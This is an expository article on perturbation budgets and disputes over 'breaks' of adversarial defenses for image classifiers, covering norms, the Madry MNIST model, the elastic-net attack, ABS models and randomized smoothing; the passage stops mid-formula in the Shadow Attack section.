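# Disputes over perturbation budgets in breaks of adversarial defenses

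## What a perturbation budget is and when a break respects it

An adversarial image is a picture altered to make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" or "truck", give the wrong answer. The alteration is usually small. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints an example in which an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labels the result a gibbon. Defenses are classifiers built or trained to withstand such changes, and breaks are published attacks meant to show that a defense is weaker than claimed. Few defenses have held up well against these attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 proposed defenses that just three attack papers had shown to be weaker than reported.

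No defense can withstand every change, since an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Defenders sometimes respond to a break by saying that the attacker exceeded the budget, and critics sometimes complain that the budget was so small that keeping to it proved little. Judging either complaint requires care with units.

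### Measuring a change

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) per pixel for a colour image. An image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers, and one in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. An attack changes some of these numbers, and a norm measures the size of the changes as a single number.

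Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three most widely used norms. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. They count a colour pixel once even if all three of its values changed, so papers that count values instead can report a number up to three times as large. L2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any one value, with no limit on how many values change. A fourth norm, L1, is the sum of the absolute changes.

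The L∞ budget is based on how computers store images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel value and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier has no good reason to change its answer over differences that the file format discards. They use a linear model to explain why classifiers do so anyway. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the output by εmn. The effect grows with n, while the largest single change stays at ε. Carlini and Wagner later made Inception v3, a classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

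When pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, and papers often state L∞ budgets as multiples of it. A common budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Some papers round this to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. This rounding is mostly harmless, but in an 8-bit file every change is a whole number of grey levels, so a strict limit of 0.031 allows changes of at most 7 levels, while 8/255 allows 8.

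The table converts some L∞ budgets into the other units, for an attacker who changes every value by the full amount.

| Data set | L∞ change to every value | Grey levels | L2 length | L1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 = 0.0039 | 1 | 0.22 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 = 0.0314 | 8 | 1.74 | 96 |
| MNIST | 8/255 = 0.0314 | 8 | 0.88 | 25 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 | 235 |

The L2 column is the L∞ change times the square root of the number of values, so the same 8/255 gives a larger L2 value on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Budgets in different norms can be very different numbers even when they permit similar amounts of change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests L1 budgets from 2 to 12 on CIFAR-10 and from 10 to 255 on ImageNet. Although 12 is far larger than 0.0314 (8/255), an attacker who spread an L1 budget of 12 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would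 change each value by only about one grey level. The attacker could also concentrate the same budget and flip twelve values from black to white.

When a defense states its limit in one norm and the attacker works in another, the same arithmetic can show in some cases whether the attack respects the limit. On CIFAR-10, any attack within 8/255 in L∞ also stays within an L2 limit of 1.74 or more. But an attack within a much smaller L2 limit can still exceed 8/255 in L∞. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, about sixteen times what the L∞ limit allows.

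The lengths in the table are maximums. A perturbation can be shorter because the attack has to clip any change that would push a pixel below black or above white. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured the length after clipping on MNIST, where much of every image is already black and cannot get darker. One-step L∞ perturbations at 8/255 had an average L2 length of 0.67, out of a possible 0.88.

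The surest way to check that an attack stayed within its budget is to measure every finished image. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) does this for 120,000 attacked images saved as 8-bit files. None exceeded 8/255. About 6% were identical to the originals, nearly always because the attack's changes were so small that rounding removed them.

### The same number on normalised pixels

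Much confusion comes from classifiers that normalise their inputs. They take raw pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, subtract the mean of each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation σ, so a raw change of ε becomes a change of ε/σ. If σ is 0.25, a round figure close to the value for CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) on raw pixels corresponds to 0.125 on normalised ones. A researcher who applies 0.031 to the normalised values changes the raw pixels by at most 0.0078, or two grey levels, which is a quarter of the intended budget. Applying 0.125 to raw pixels makes the budget four times too large. Since σ can differ between the red, green and blue channels, one limit on normalised pixels can also correspond to three different limits on raw pixels.

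*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) always defines its perturbation budget in raw pixel values. When the model takes standardised inputs, the code converts the budget so that the raw limit stays the same.

Early papers were less uniform. Goodfellow and colleagues made their well-known ImageNet example with ε = 0.007, which equals one grey level after the input conversion used by GoogLeNet, the network they attacked. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be 1.8 grey levels. For CIFAR-10 they used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the change was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Converting that to grey levels requires the preprocessing code.

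### Robust accuracy and its curve

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under any change of size up to ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it using d, the size of the smallest change to a given image that makes the classifier err. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of test images for which d is greater than ε, and the robust accuracy curve plots that share against ε, starting at ε = 0.

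Suppose a test set has five images, with d equal to 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. The classifier gets the first image wrong even when it is unperturbed, so the curve starts at 80%, the accuracy on clean images. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, accuracy is 40%, because only the last two images have a larger d. Accuracy reaches zero at a budget of 0.09.

The true curve can never rise as the budget grows, because an attacker with a budget of 0.04 may make every change allowed to an attacker with a budget of 0.02. A larger budget can therefore remove images from the count but cannot add any.

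For networks of realistic size, though, computing d exactly is usually infeasible. Attacks give only an upper bound. If an attack finds a harmful change of size 0.05, d is at most 0.05, but a better attack might find one of size 0.03. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a weak attack makes a defense look stronger than it is.

A fixed-budget attack searches for the most harmful change within a given ε, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The usual fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and after each step it pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. The earliest minimum-norm attack, by Szegedy and colleagues, minimised a weighted sum of the squared L2 length of the change and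 a penalty for not reaching the wrong label. It tried different weights to find the closest adversarial image it could. The Carlini-Wagner attack develops the same idea.

A minimum-norm attack with no cap on perturbation size should eventually succeed on every image, if necessary by turning it into a picture of something else. Its 100% success rate is therefore not evidence that it breaks a defense within any particular budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers who use such attacks to report the distances they needed, or to set a threshold and count every image beyond it as a failed attack.

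Fixed-budget attacks have a different weakness. They typically run afresh at each ε, and a run can get stuck at a large budget where an earlier run succeeded at a small one. The defense's measured accuracy then rises with the budget, which its true accuracy under attack cannot do, and Carlini and colleagues treat such a rise as a sign that the attack is flawed. Gilmer and colleagues use "hardness inversion" for the wider pattern in which a defense appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker.

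### The grey image

A large enough perturbation budget makes defense impossible. For L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough, because every value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. An attacker can therefore turn every image into the same grey square. Whatever the classifier answers for that square is right only for images of one class, so no architecture or training method can exceed 10% accuracy on a test set of ten equal classes.

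Carlini and colleagues use this argument to check evaluations. If a paper reports 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, its attack has failed to find changes that certainly exist. That budget assumes pixels that run from 0 to 1. For pixels that run from −1 to 1, the equivalent budget is 1.0.

Many images become unrecognisable well before that. On CIFAR-10, according to Carlini and colleagues, noise with an L∞ size of 0.2 makes most images completely unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained why digits tolerate so much noise. An MNIST pixel mostly records whether there is ink, so its value can vary within a range of width 0.5 without making the digit hard to read. In L2, Carlini and colleagues put the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label at less than 9. Changing every pixel by 0.3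 already gives an L2 distance of 8.4, so an L2 limit loose enough to allow all such changes would come close to letting the attacker replace a typical digit with another one.

A perturbation budget is meant to keep changes too small to alter an image's true class. A researcher who attacks ten thousand test images relies on this to reuse the original labels instead of checking what each altered image depicts. If the budget ε is too large, the assumption fails, and some of the model outputs counted as errors may correctly describe the altered images.

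### What the parties disagree about

A perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may do and know. In their 2018 conference talk, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave the example of a defense that is robust when L2 distortion is less than 5, against an attacker with white-box knowledge, meaning full access to the network. They added a hypothetical claim of 90% accuracy on ImageNet. An experiment could disprove that claim, which is why Carlini and colleagues insist on threat models. Without one, they write, defense proposals are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". The grey square is the trivial refutation. If the attacker may choose the budget, every classifier can be broken, so we learn nothing from breaking any one of them.

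Hence the rule they lay down for breaks. If a defense claims to resist L2 changes up to 1.5, the attacker has to produce adversarial images within 1.5. Images within 0.1 in L∞ would be useful research, because they might show that the defense has limited value in practice, but they would not amount to a break, since the defense never claimed to resist them. (On CIFAR-10 a change of 0.1 to every value has an L2 length of 5.5, far outside the claim.)

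When defenders say that a break exceeded the perturbation budget they claimed to resist, measuring the perturbations can settle the dispute, given the norm, the pixel scale and the final images. If some images are over the limit, the attacker can discard them or rerun the attack at the claimed budget. The strength of the break then depends on the attacks that still succeed.

Measurement does not settle a dispute when a defense claimed little but readers thought it claimed much. Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 under a title that promises robustness in general, and a critic then reduces the accuracy to zero at 8/255. Both results can be correct, and the critic's does not refute the paper's. A break in the strict sense would have to lower the 60% at 1/255. The two sides can still disagree about whether a change of one grey level was worth defending against, and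 whether the paper made clear that it defended against nothing larger.

Other defenses were published without a budget, so the attacker has to choose one. Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers do not clearly state their rules and leave readers to infer them from the evaluation. Anyone attacking such a defense will probably use the same budget as earlier work on the same data set. The defenders may object afterwards that they had a smaller one in mind, but the objection is weak, because if they set no limit, an attacker can fairly test their claim at any size that leaves the picture recognisable, which rules out 0.5.

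### The objection that norm budgets are a game

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that perturbation budgets deserve so much attention. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may change it by up to ε in some norm. When a paper cites security as its motive, they call this setup an abstract, toy game with no tie to any specific security concern. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that no human could notice, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

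They add that norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person, but for most images it is a large change in any of the norms.

An MNIST experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows that a classifier can be robust within its stated budget and still misread digits that any person can read. They took the classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ changes of 0.3, which nobody at the time had broken within that limit, and let the attacker change any pixel more than two pixels from the digit's strokes. The digits stayed legible, and accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six queries to the model. Neither attack is a break under the rule of Carlini and colleagues. The background changes were so large that a norm budget allowing them would also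 have included images of other digits, and Gilmer and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the norm-bounded threat model as highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They defend it on the grounds that a precise limit makes work on defenses testable, and that a classifier which fails within a small norm budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. By this reasoning, a break within the budget is good evidence that a defense is weak, but surviving attacks within the budget is very little evidence that it would withstand a less restricted attacker.

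Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers and the 2014 paper that introduced the L∞ budget. According to Gilmer and colleagues, he and his 2014 co-authors meant norm-bounded changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues say that the best solutions so far mostly optimise the norm-bounded score directly and do not seem to carry over. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that research on small changes can still be useful basic science if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks.

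Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to specify in each security paper what the attacker can and cannot do, and to base those limits on a real system. On that view, an attack that ignores ε may well be the better guide to whether a defense is worth deploying, though whoever proposes the attack would still have to show that a real attacker could and would do the same.

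## The L1 attack on the Madry MNIST model, beyond its limit of 0.3

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) deliberately ignored the perturbation limit, ε. They attacked an MNIST digit classifier whose makers claimed robustness to L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and fooled it on nearly every digit with changes about three times that size. Whether this counts against the classifier depends on what its makers had claimed, which included slightly more than the 0.3 limit.

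### The model and the challenge

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe how they trained the classifier, usually called the Madry model. Their method is adversarial training, which means training a network on images that an attack has already altered. They state the aim as a formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

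Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which is large when the network does badly. The change δ can be anything within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most harmful change, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. PGD approximates the inner maximum. For each training image, it starts at a random point within 0.3 of the original and takes 40 steps of 0.01. The training then adjusts the weights to make the network classify the altered image correctly.

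The network is small, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean test digits but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which ran PGD for 100 steps from 20 starting points.

In June 2017, Madry and his colleagues invited other researchers to find stronger attacks on their MNIST model, and published the rules and results on a web page, *mnist challenge* (2017). An attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3, and a script checked every submission against that limit. At first the network's weights were secret, so entrants had to make adversarial images on other networks and hope that they would transfer, meaning that they would fool the hidden network too. The best of these entries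 left the model with 92.76% accuracy.

Madry et al. released the model's weights on 19 October 2017 and opened a second leaderboard for attacks with full access to the model. Their own PGD runs set the starting accuracy at 89.62%. By August 2021, almost four years later, the best attack within the 0.3 limit had lowered it by only 1.6 percentage points, to 88.00%. The challenge closed to submissions in 2022.

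### How the elastic-net attack works

Sharma and Chen objected to the rule because, in their view, it handicaps any attack that does not minimise L∞ and "imposes an unrealistic constraint on the attacker". They first posted their paper under a title that began with "Breaking" and changed the word to "Attacking" a day later. A version went to a workshop at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, with an abstract in which they openly stated that they had relaxed the constraint.

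The attack was their own. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had introduced it a month earlier as the elastic-net attack, a minimum-norm attack that extends the Carlini-Wagner attack. For an original image x₀, it looks for an image x, with every pixel between 0 and 1, that minimises

c · f(x) + β · L1(x − x₀) + L2(x − x₀)²

The first term rewards fooling the network and the other two penalise the size of the change. As in earlier minimum-norm attacks, the attack tries several values of the weight c. When the attacker will accept any wrong answer, f is

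f(x) = max( Z_true − Z_other, −κ )

where Z_true is the network's raw score for the correct class and Z_other is its highest score for any other class.

The constant κ is the confidence margin. With κ = 0, f stops falling once a wrong class's score equals the right class's, and from then on the attack only makes the change smaller. The final image therefore lies just across the border between two classes, and another network, whose border is in a slightly different place, may well classify it correctly. With κ = 10, f keeps falling until the wrong class's score is 10 higher. Because the network converts scores to probabilities exponentially, that makes the wrong class about 22,000 times as probable as the right one. Images made with a large κ transfer better to other networks, but they need larger changes.

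The weight β controls how heavily the attack penalises the L1 sum. Suppose an attacker can fool a network either by changing one pixel by 0.8 or by changing ten pixels by 0.08 each. The squared L2 penalty is 0.64 for the single pixel and 0.064 for the ten, so minimising only L2 strongly favours spreading the change out. The L1 sum is 0.8 in both cases. Adding the L1 sum to the objective makes the attack more likely to concentrate its changes on a few pixels.

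Chen and colleagues enforce this with an extra operation after every step. If a pixel differs from its original value by β or less, the attack restores that value; otherwise, it moves the pixel back toward it by β. With β = 0.01, a pixel changed from 0.20 to 0.207 returns to 0.20, while one changed from 0.20 to 0.35 moves back to 0.34, so only larger changes accumulate. With β = 0, the operation does nothing, and the objective becomes that of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

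### What transferred

Sharma and Chen computed their images by attacking three undefended networks at once, on the theory that an image that fools all three is more likely to fool a fourth. They then tested the images on the Madry model. They used 1,000 random test digits.

The L1 term helped most when the confidence margin, κ, was low. At κ = 10, raising the term's weight, β, from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased the success rate from 5.7% to 14.1%, and raising it to 0.01 increased the rate to 39.9%. At κ = 50, the rate was about 99% for every β tested. The largest β tested was 0.01, so a larger one might have done better.

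The table gives their results for attacks that accept any wrong answer, with β = 0.01 for EAD. They averaged the perturbation sizes over only the images where the attack succeeded. For comparison, the last row gives the largest sizes that the limit of 0.3 permits.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
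| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Maximum under the rule | | 235 | 8.4 | 0.30 |

Sharma and Chen stress the contrast with PGD, whose changes to the images were more than three times as large in L2 as EAD's at κ = 30. This comparison favors EAD because they ran PGD at the budget that gave it the highest success rate. A smaller budget would have produced smaller changes with a somewhat lower success rate. When they made the images on a single undefended network, PGD reached a success rate of 99.7% at a budget of 0.7. Budgets above 0.5 are also large enough to erase any digit, so success at those budgets is not impressive.

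The Carlini-Wagner rows are a better comparison for EAD. EAD fools the model more often at every κ and always with a smaller L1 sum, but its L2 lengths are somewhat greater. Its advantage is larger in targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. In those attacks, EAD succeeded on 98.5% of digits at κ = 50, compared with 92.9% for Carlini-Wagner and 68.5% for PGD at its best setting.

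### Whether it was a break

Under Carlini and colleagues' later rule, the attack did not count as a break, because the average distortion of the EAD images at κ = 30 was more than three times the claimed limit. The challenge's script would have rejected the images, and *mnist challenge* lists no entry from Sharma and Chen and no reply to them. A few months later, Athalye and colleagues attacked a group of defenses and kept to the threat model set in each defense's paper.

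Some of Sharma and Chen's results favor the model, because changes of roughly the permitted size almost never fooled it when transferred from another network. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 10 on a single undefended network, only 1.8% of the attacked digits fooled the Madry model, hardly more than the 1.2% of clean digits it gets wrong. The changes in those successful images had a mean L∞ size of 0.156, about half the limit.

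Mądry and colleagues disclosed the model's weakness past the limit by plotting its accuracy against ε and noting in the caption that it drops sharply soon after 0.3. The plot appeared no later than the 2018 conference version of their paper. Sharma and Chen also write that one should expect poor performance against PGD above 0.3. *ReabsNet* (2017), in which another group proposes a rival defense, reports the same weakness. It compares the Madry model's results under attacks capped at 0.3 and at 0.6, counting any image over the cap as a failed attack. The model withstood at least 93% of attempts with every method at 0.3, but only 15% with one of the methods at 0.6.

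The model's failure at 0.8 was already known, so Sharma and Chen's contribution was to measure how small the changes could be by other standards. At κ = 30, their changes had on average half the L2 length that the rule allows and about a seventh of the L1 sum. Those averages roughly correspond to changing 67 of the 784 pixels by half the range from black to white. The rule forbids that but lets an attacker shift all 784 pixels by 0.3, which covers the digit and its background with visible noise. Mądry and colleagues had justified their limit as a way to capture how similar two images look, though they called finding better measures of similarity an important task for later work. Anyone who accepts that justification has to explain why the noise should count as the smaller change.

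This is a good argument against using L∞ to measure visibility, but it does not establish that the EAD images look nearly unaltered, which Sharma and Chen also claim. Their evidence for "minimal visual distortion" is a few sample pictures, all made with κ = 10, a setting at which the untargeted attack failed on three out of five digits. They show no pictures from κ = 30, where the attack nearly always succeeded, and they did not ask anyone to read the altered digits.

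Some of those digits may no longer have been legible. Mądry and colleagues show adversarial digits with L2 changes of 4.5 and comment that they could confuse even a human. The typical MNIST digit lies less than 9 from the nearest digit of another class, so a change of 4.5 can take it halfway to that digit. EAD's mean change at κ = 30 is 4.19, not far below 4.5. Its changes probably look different from those in the samples because EAD concentrates them on fewer pixels, but only a test with human readers could show how many of the successes were real errors by the model.

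In their remark about 4.5, Mądry and colleagues also claimed that their model keeps "quite good accuracy" under L2 changes of that size, although they had trained it only against L∞ changes. EAD's results are hard to reconcile with this claim. Its images at κ = 30 fooled the model 94.5% of the time with changes whose average L2 length was below 4.5, and the changes at κ = 10 were much shorter. Sharma and Chen did not make this comparison, and they report only averages, so the exact share of successes below 4.5 is unknown. But it would have been a stronger charge than the one they made, because the defenders had said their model could handle changes of that size.

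### Retraining at larger budgets

Sharma and Chen tested whether training the model for a larger budget would protect it against attacks beyond 0.3. They used the same network and the same 40-step PGD, at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. The training worked up to 0.3, with accuracy under attack of 95.53% at a budget of 0.1, 92.65% at 0.2 and 91.14% at 0.3, while accuracy on clean digits stayed above 98%. At 0.4, both accuracies fell to 11.35%.

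The 11.35% accuracy is the share of ones in the MNIST test set (1,135 of 10,000 digits), so a network that answers "one" to every image gets that score whether or not the images are attacked. At 0.7 the accuracy was 10.28%, the share of sevens. Training had produced networks that gave every image the same answer. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure at 0.3 in networks smaller than their final one. They explained that when a network has too little capacity, training sacrifices accuracy on ordinary images to gain any robustness.

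Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 is the largest budget at which this model can learn, and they called the failure above it understandable because larger changes are so plainly visible. This explanation does not fit well, because visibility to a person has no direct bearing on whether training succeeds, and they acknowledge that noise at 0.3 is already plain to see. Failure is unavoidable from 0.5 upwards, where any image can be turned into the grey square, but not at 0.4. With that budget, a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white pixel can fall only to 0.6, so the two remain distinguishable. The experiment shows that one training recipe failed on one small network somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. Sharma and Chen report no attempt with a larger network, or with a budget that started small and grew during training.

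Within a year there was evidence that a classifier could do much better at 0.4, although it came from a different kind of model.

### The same model in three norms

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, compared the Madry model with five others in L0, L2 and L∞. They ran many attacks on each model and recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. They used the sizes of these changes to plot each model's robust accuracy against the budget in each norm. They also reported the median size, the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. They preferred the median because accuracy at a single budget depends on the budget chosen.

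Two of the models were their own. The first, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), has a separate generative network for each of the ten digits, trained to produce only images of that digit. To classify an image, ABS searches for the closest match each network can produce and chooses the digit whose network fits the image best. The second, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white. The others were an ordinary network, a similar one with rounded pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

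The table shows the median size of the smallest change found, followed by the accuracy at a fixed budget in each norm.

| Model | L∞: median; accuracy at 0.3 | L2: median; accuracy at 1.5 | L0: median; accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08; 0% | 1.1; 8% | 9; 19% |
| Network with rounded pixels | 0.34; 64% | 0.9; 3% | 11; 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.19; 22% | 1.5; 53% | 10; 34% |
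| Madry model | 0.34; 88% | 1.4; 35% | 4; 0% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44; 77% | 1.3; 39% | 36; 82% |
| ABS | 0.23; 8% | 2.3; 80% | 22; 78% |

The L∞ column shows the size of the drop that Mądry and colleagues had mentioned. Their model's accuracy falls from 88% at 0.3 to 50% at 0.34, a loss of 38 points over about ten grey levels. Binary ABS starts lower, at 77%, but declines more slowly and does not reach 50% until 0.44. The Madry model is therefore more accurate at 0.3, but Binary ABS would be more accurate at 0.35. Schott and colleagues call the Madry model's lead an artifact of the threshold. That seems a little harsh, since Mądry and colleagues built the model to meet that threshold, but moving ε by 0.05 can reverse a ranking of defenses based on a single value.

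Binary ABS also classified more than half the digits correctly at 0.4 under every attack in the study. The collapse in Sharma and Chen's retraining is therefore not evidence that all defenses fail at that budget.

Part of the explanation is that most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white, and rounding at 0.5 removes any change to such a pixel that is smaller than 0.5. Small changes can affect only the greyish pixels at the edges of the strokes. Rounding alone gave an otherwise ordinary network the same median as the Madry model, 0.34. Schott and colleagues conclude that the Madry model does not do much better than simple rounding. That holds for the medians, but at the claimed budget of 0.3 the Madry model is ahead by 24 points.

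The Mądry model performs much worse in the other norms. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the digits, compared with nine for the ordinary network. In L2, the median perturbation that fooled it was 1.4, barely above the ordinary network's 1.1 and far below the 4.5 at which Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy. Schott and colleagues point out that the earlier plot implied a median above 5.

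The discrepancy came from the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues had used PGD, which follows the network's gradients. When Schott and colleagues adapted PGD to L2, the Madry model still appeared robust, with a median of 4.8. Their lower figure came from the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. It starts with an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, checking after each step that the network still misclassifies it. The Madry model seems to show gradient masking in L2, meaning that its gradients mislead an attacker although adversarial images exist nearby. The L2 claim was therefore wrong by a wide margin, as a single additional attack showed. The L∞ claim held up against similar gradient-free attacks, including the Square Attack, which left the model with 88.25% accuracy on the public leaderboard in 2020.

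EAD's images had to transfer from other networks and carry a generous confidence margin, and they averaged 2.64 in L2 at κ = 10. With direct access to the model, changes of 1.4 or less were enough to fool it on half the digits. Since 1.4 is less than a sixth of 9, the objection that the digit itself might have changed is much weaker here.

Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of their ABS model makes gradients hard to compute, which may have given it an unfair advantage, and they designed a special attack to compensate. The design also did not carry over easily to photographs. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of clean test images correctly. For L2, they also calculated, for each digit, a size below which no change can alter ABS's answer, provided that its internal search finds the best match. This size averaged 0.69, while the smallest successful changes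 found by the attacks had a median size of 2.3. It remained unknown whether a better attack could succeed with changes between those sizes.

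## Attacks outside the guaranteed radius of certified defenses

Schott and colleagues calculated, for each digit, a size below which no L2 change could alter their model's answer. This size is called a certified radius, and a certified defense can supply one with each answer. Attackers and defenders have nothing to dispute inside the radius, because the proof covers every possible attack there. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presented an attack that goes outside the radius to make certified classifiers give wrong labels and attach certificates to them.

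### What a certificate guarantees

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within some set around it. The set is often an L2 or L∞ ball, which contains all images within a given distance of the input. The guarantee applies even if the prediction is wrong. If the classifier labels a panda a gibbon, the certificate guarantees that it will also label every image in that set a gibbon.

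Exact certification methods determine whether any change within the radius alters the label, but in 2019 they worked only on networks of moderate size. Conservative methods scale better but sometimes fail to certify an image even when no harmful change exists. For a correctly labelled image, a certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At any r, true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

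### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a "base" classifier into a certified one. It makes many copies of an image and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy. The base classifier labels all the copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the top label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an L2 length below

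R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. In practice they assume the worst case for the runner-up, pB = 1 − pA, which reduces the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies agreeing, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. An L2 perturbation of that size could change one value in a CIFAR-10 image by 64% of its range, or all 3,072 values by just under 3 grey levels each. Covering every L∞ change within 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires about 99.97% of the copies to agree.

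The proof uses the fact that changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the base classifier cannot label them very differently. The worst case is a base classifier whose border between the two labels is flat and at right angles to the change. A change of length s can therefore lower the majority label's share of the noisy copies from 90% to Φ(1.28 − s/σ) at most. With σ = 0.5, that share is 61% at s = 0.5 and reaches 50% at s = 0.64, where the guarantee ends. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier beyond the 90% share.

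Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on its probability. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The chance that it returns too large a radius is at most 0.1%. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is a little under 4σ. Certifying a single ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Their best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

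Cohen and colleagues note that a change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to even that their faster prediction procedure, which uses fewer copies, often abstains. Beyond the radius, the label may change but often does not. When Cohen and colleagues attacked correctly labelled ImageNet images with a form of PGD, they succeeded on 17% at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius.

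### The Shadow Attack

Just across the border between two classes, where an ordinary attack tends to stop, the noisy copies disagree, so the smoothed classifier abstains or issues a small radius. An attacker who wants a large radius for the wrong label has to push the image well into the wrong class's territory, which takes a longer change. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore removed the limit on the norm and penalised features that would make a change easy to see. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change δ and a wrong label ȳ that maximise

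−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λc · C(δ) − λtv · TV(δ) − λs · Dissim(δ)

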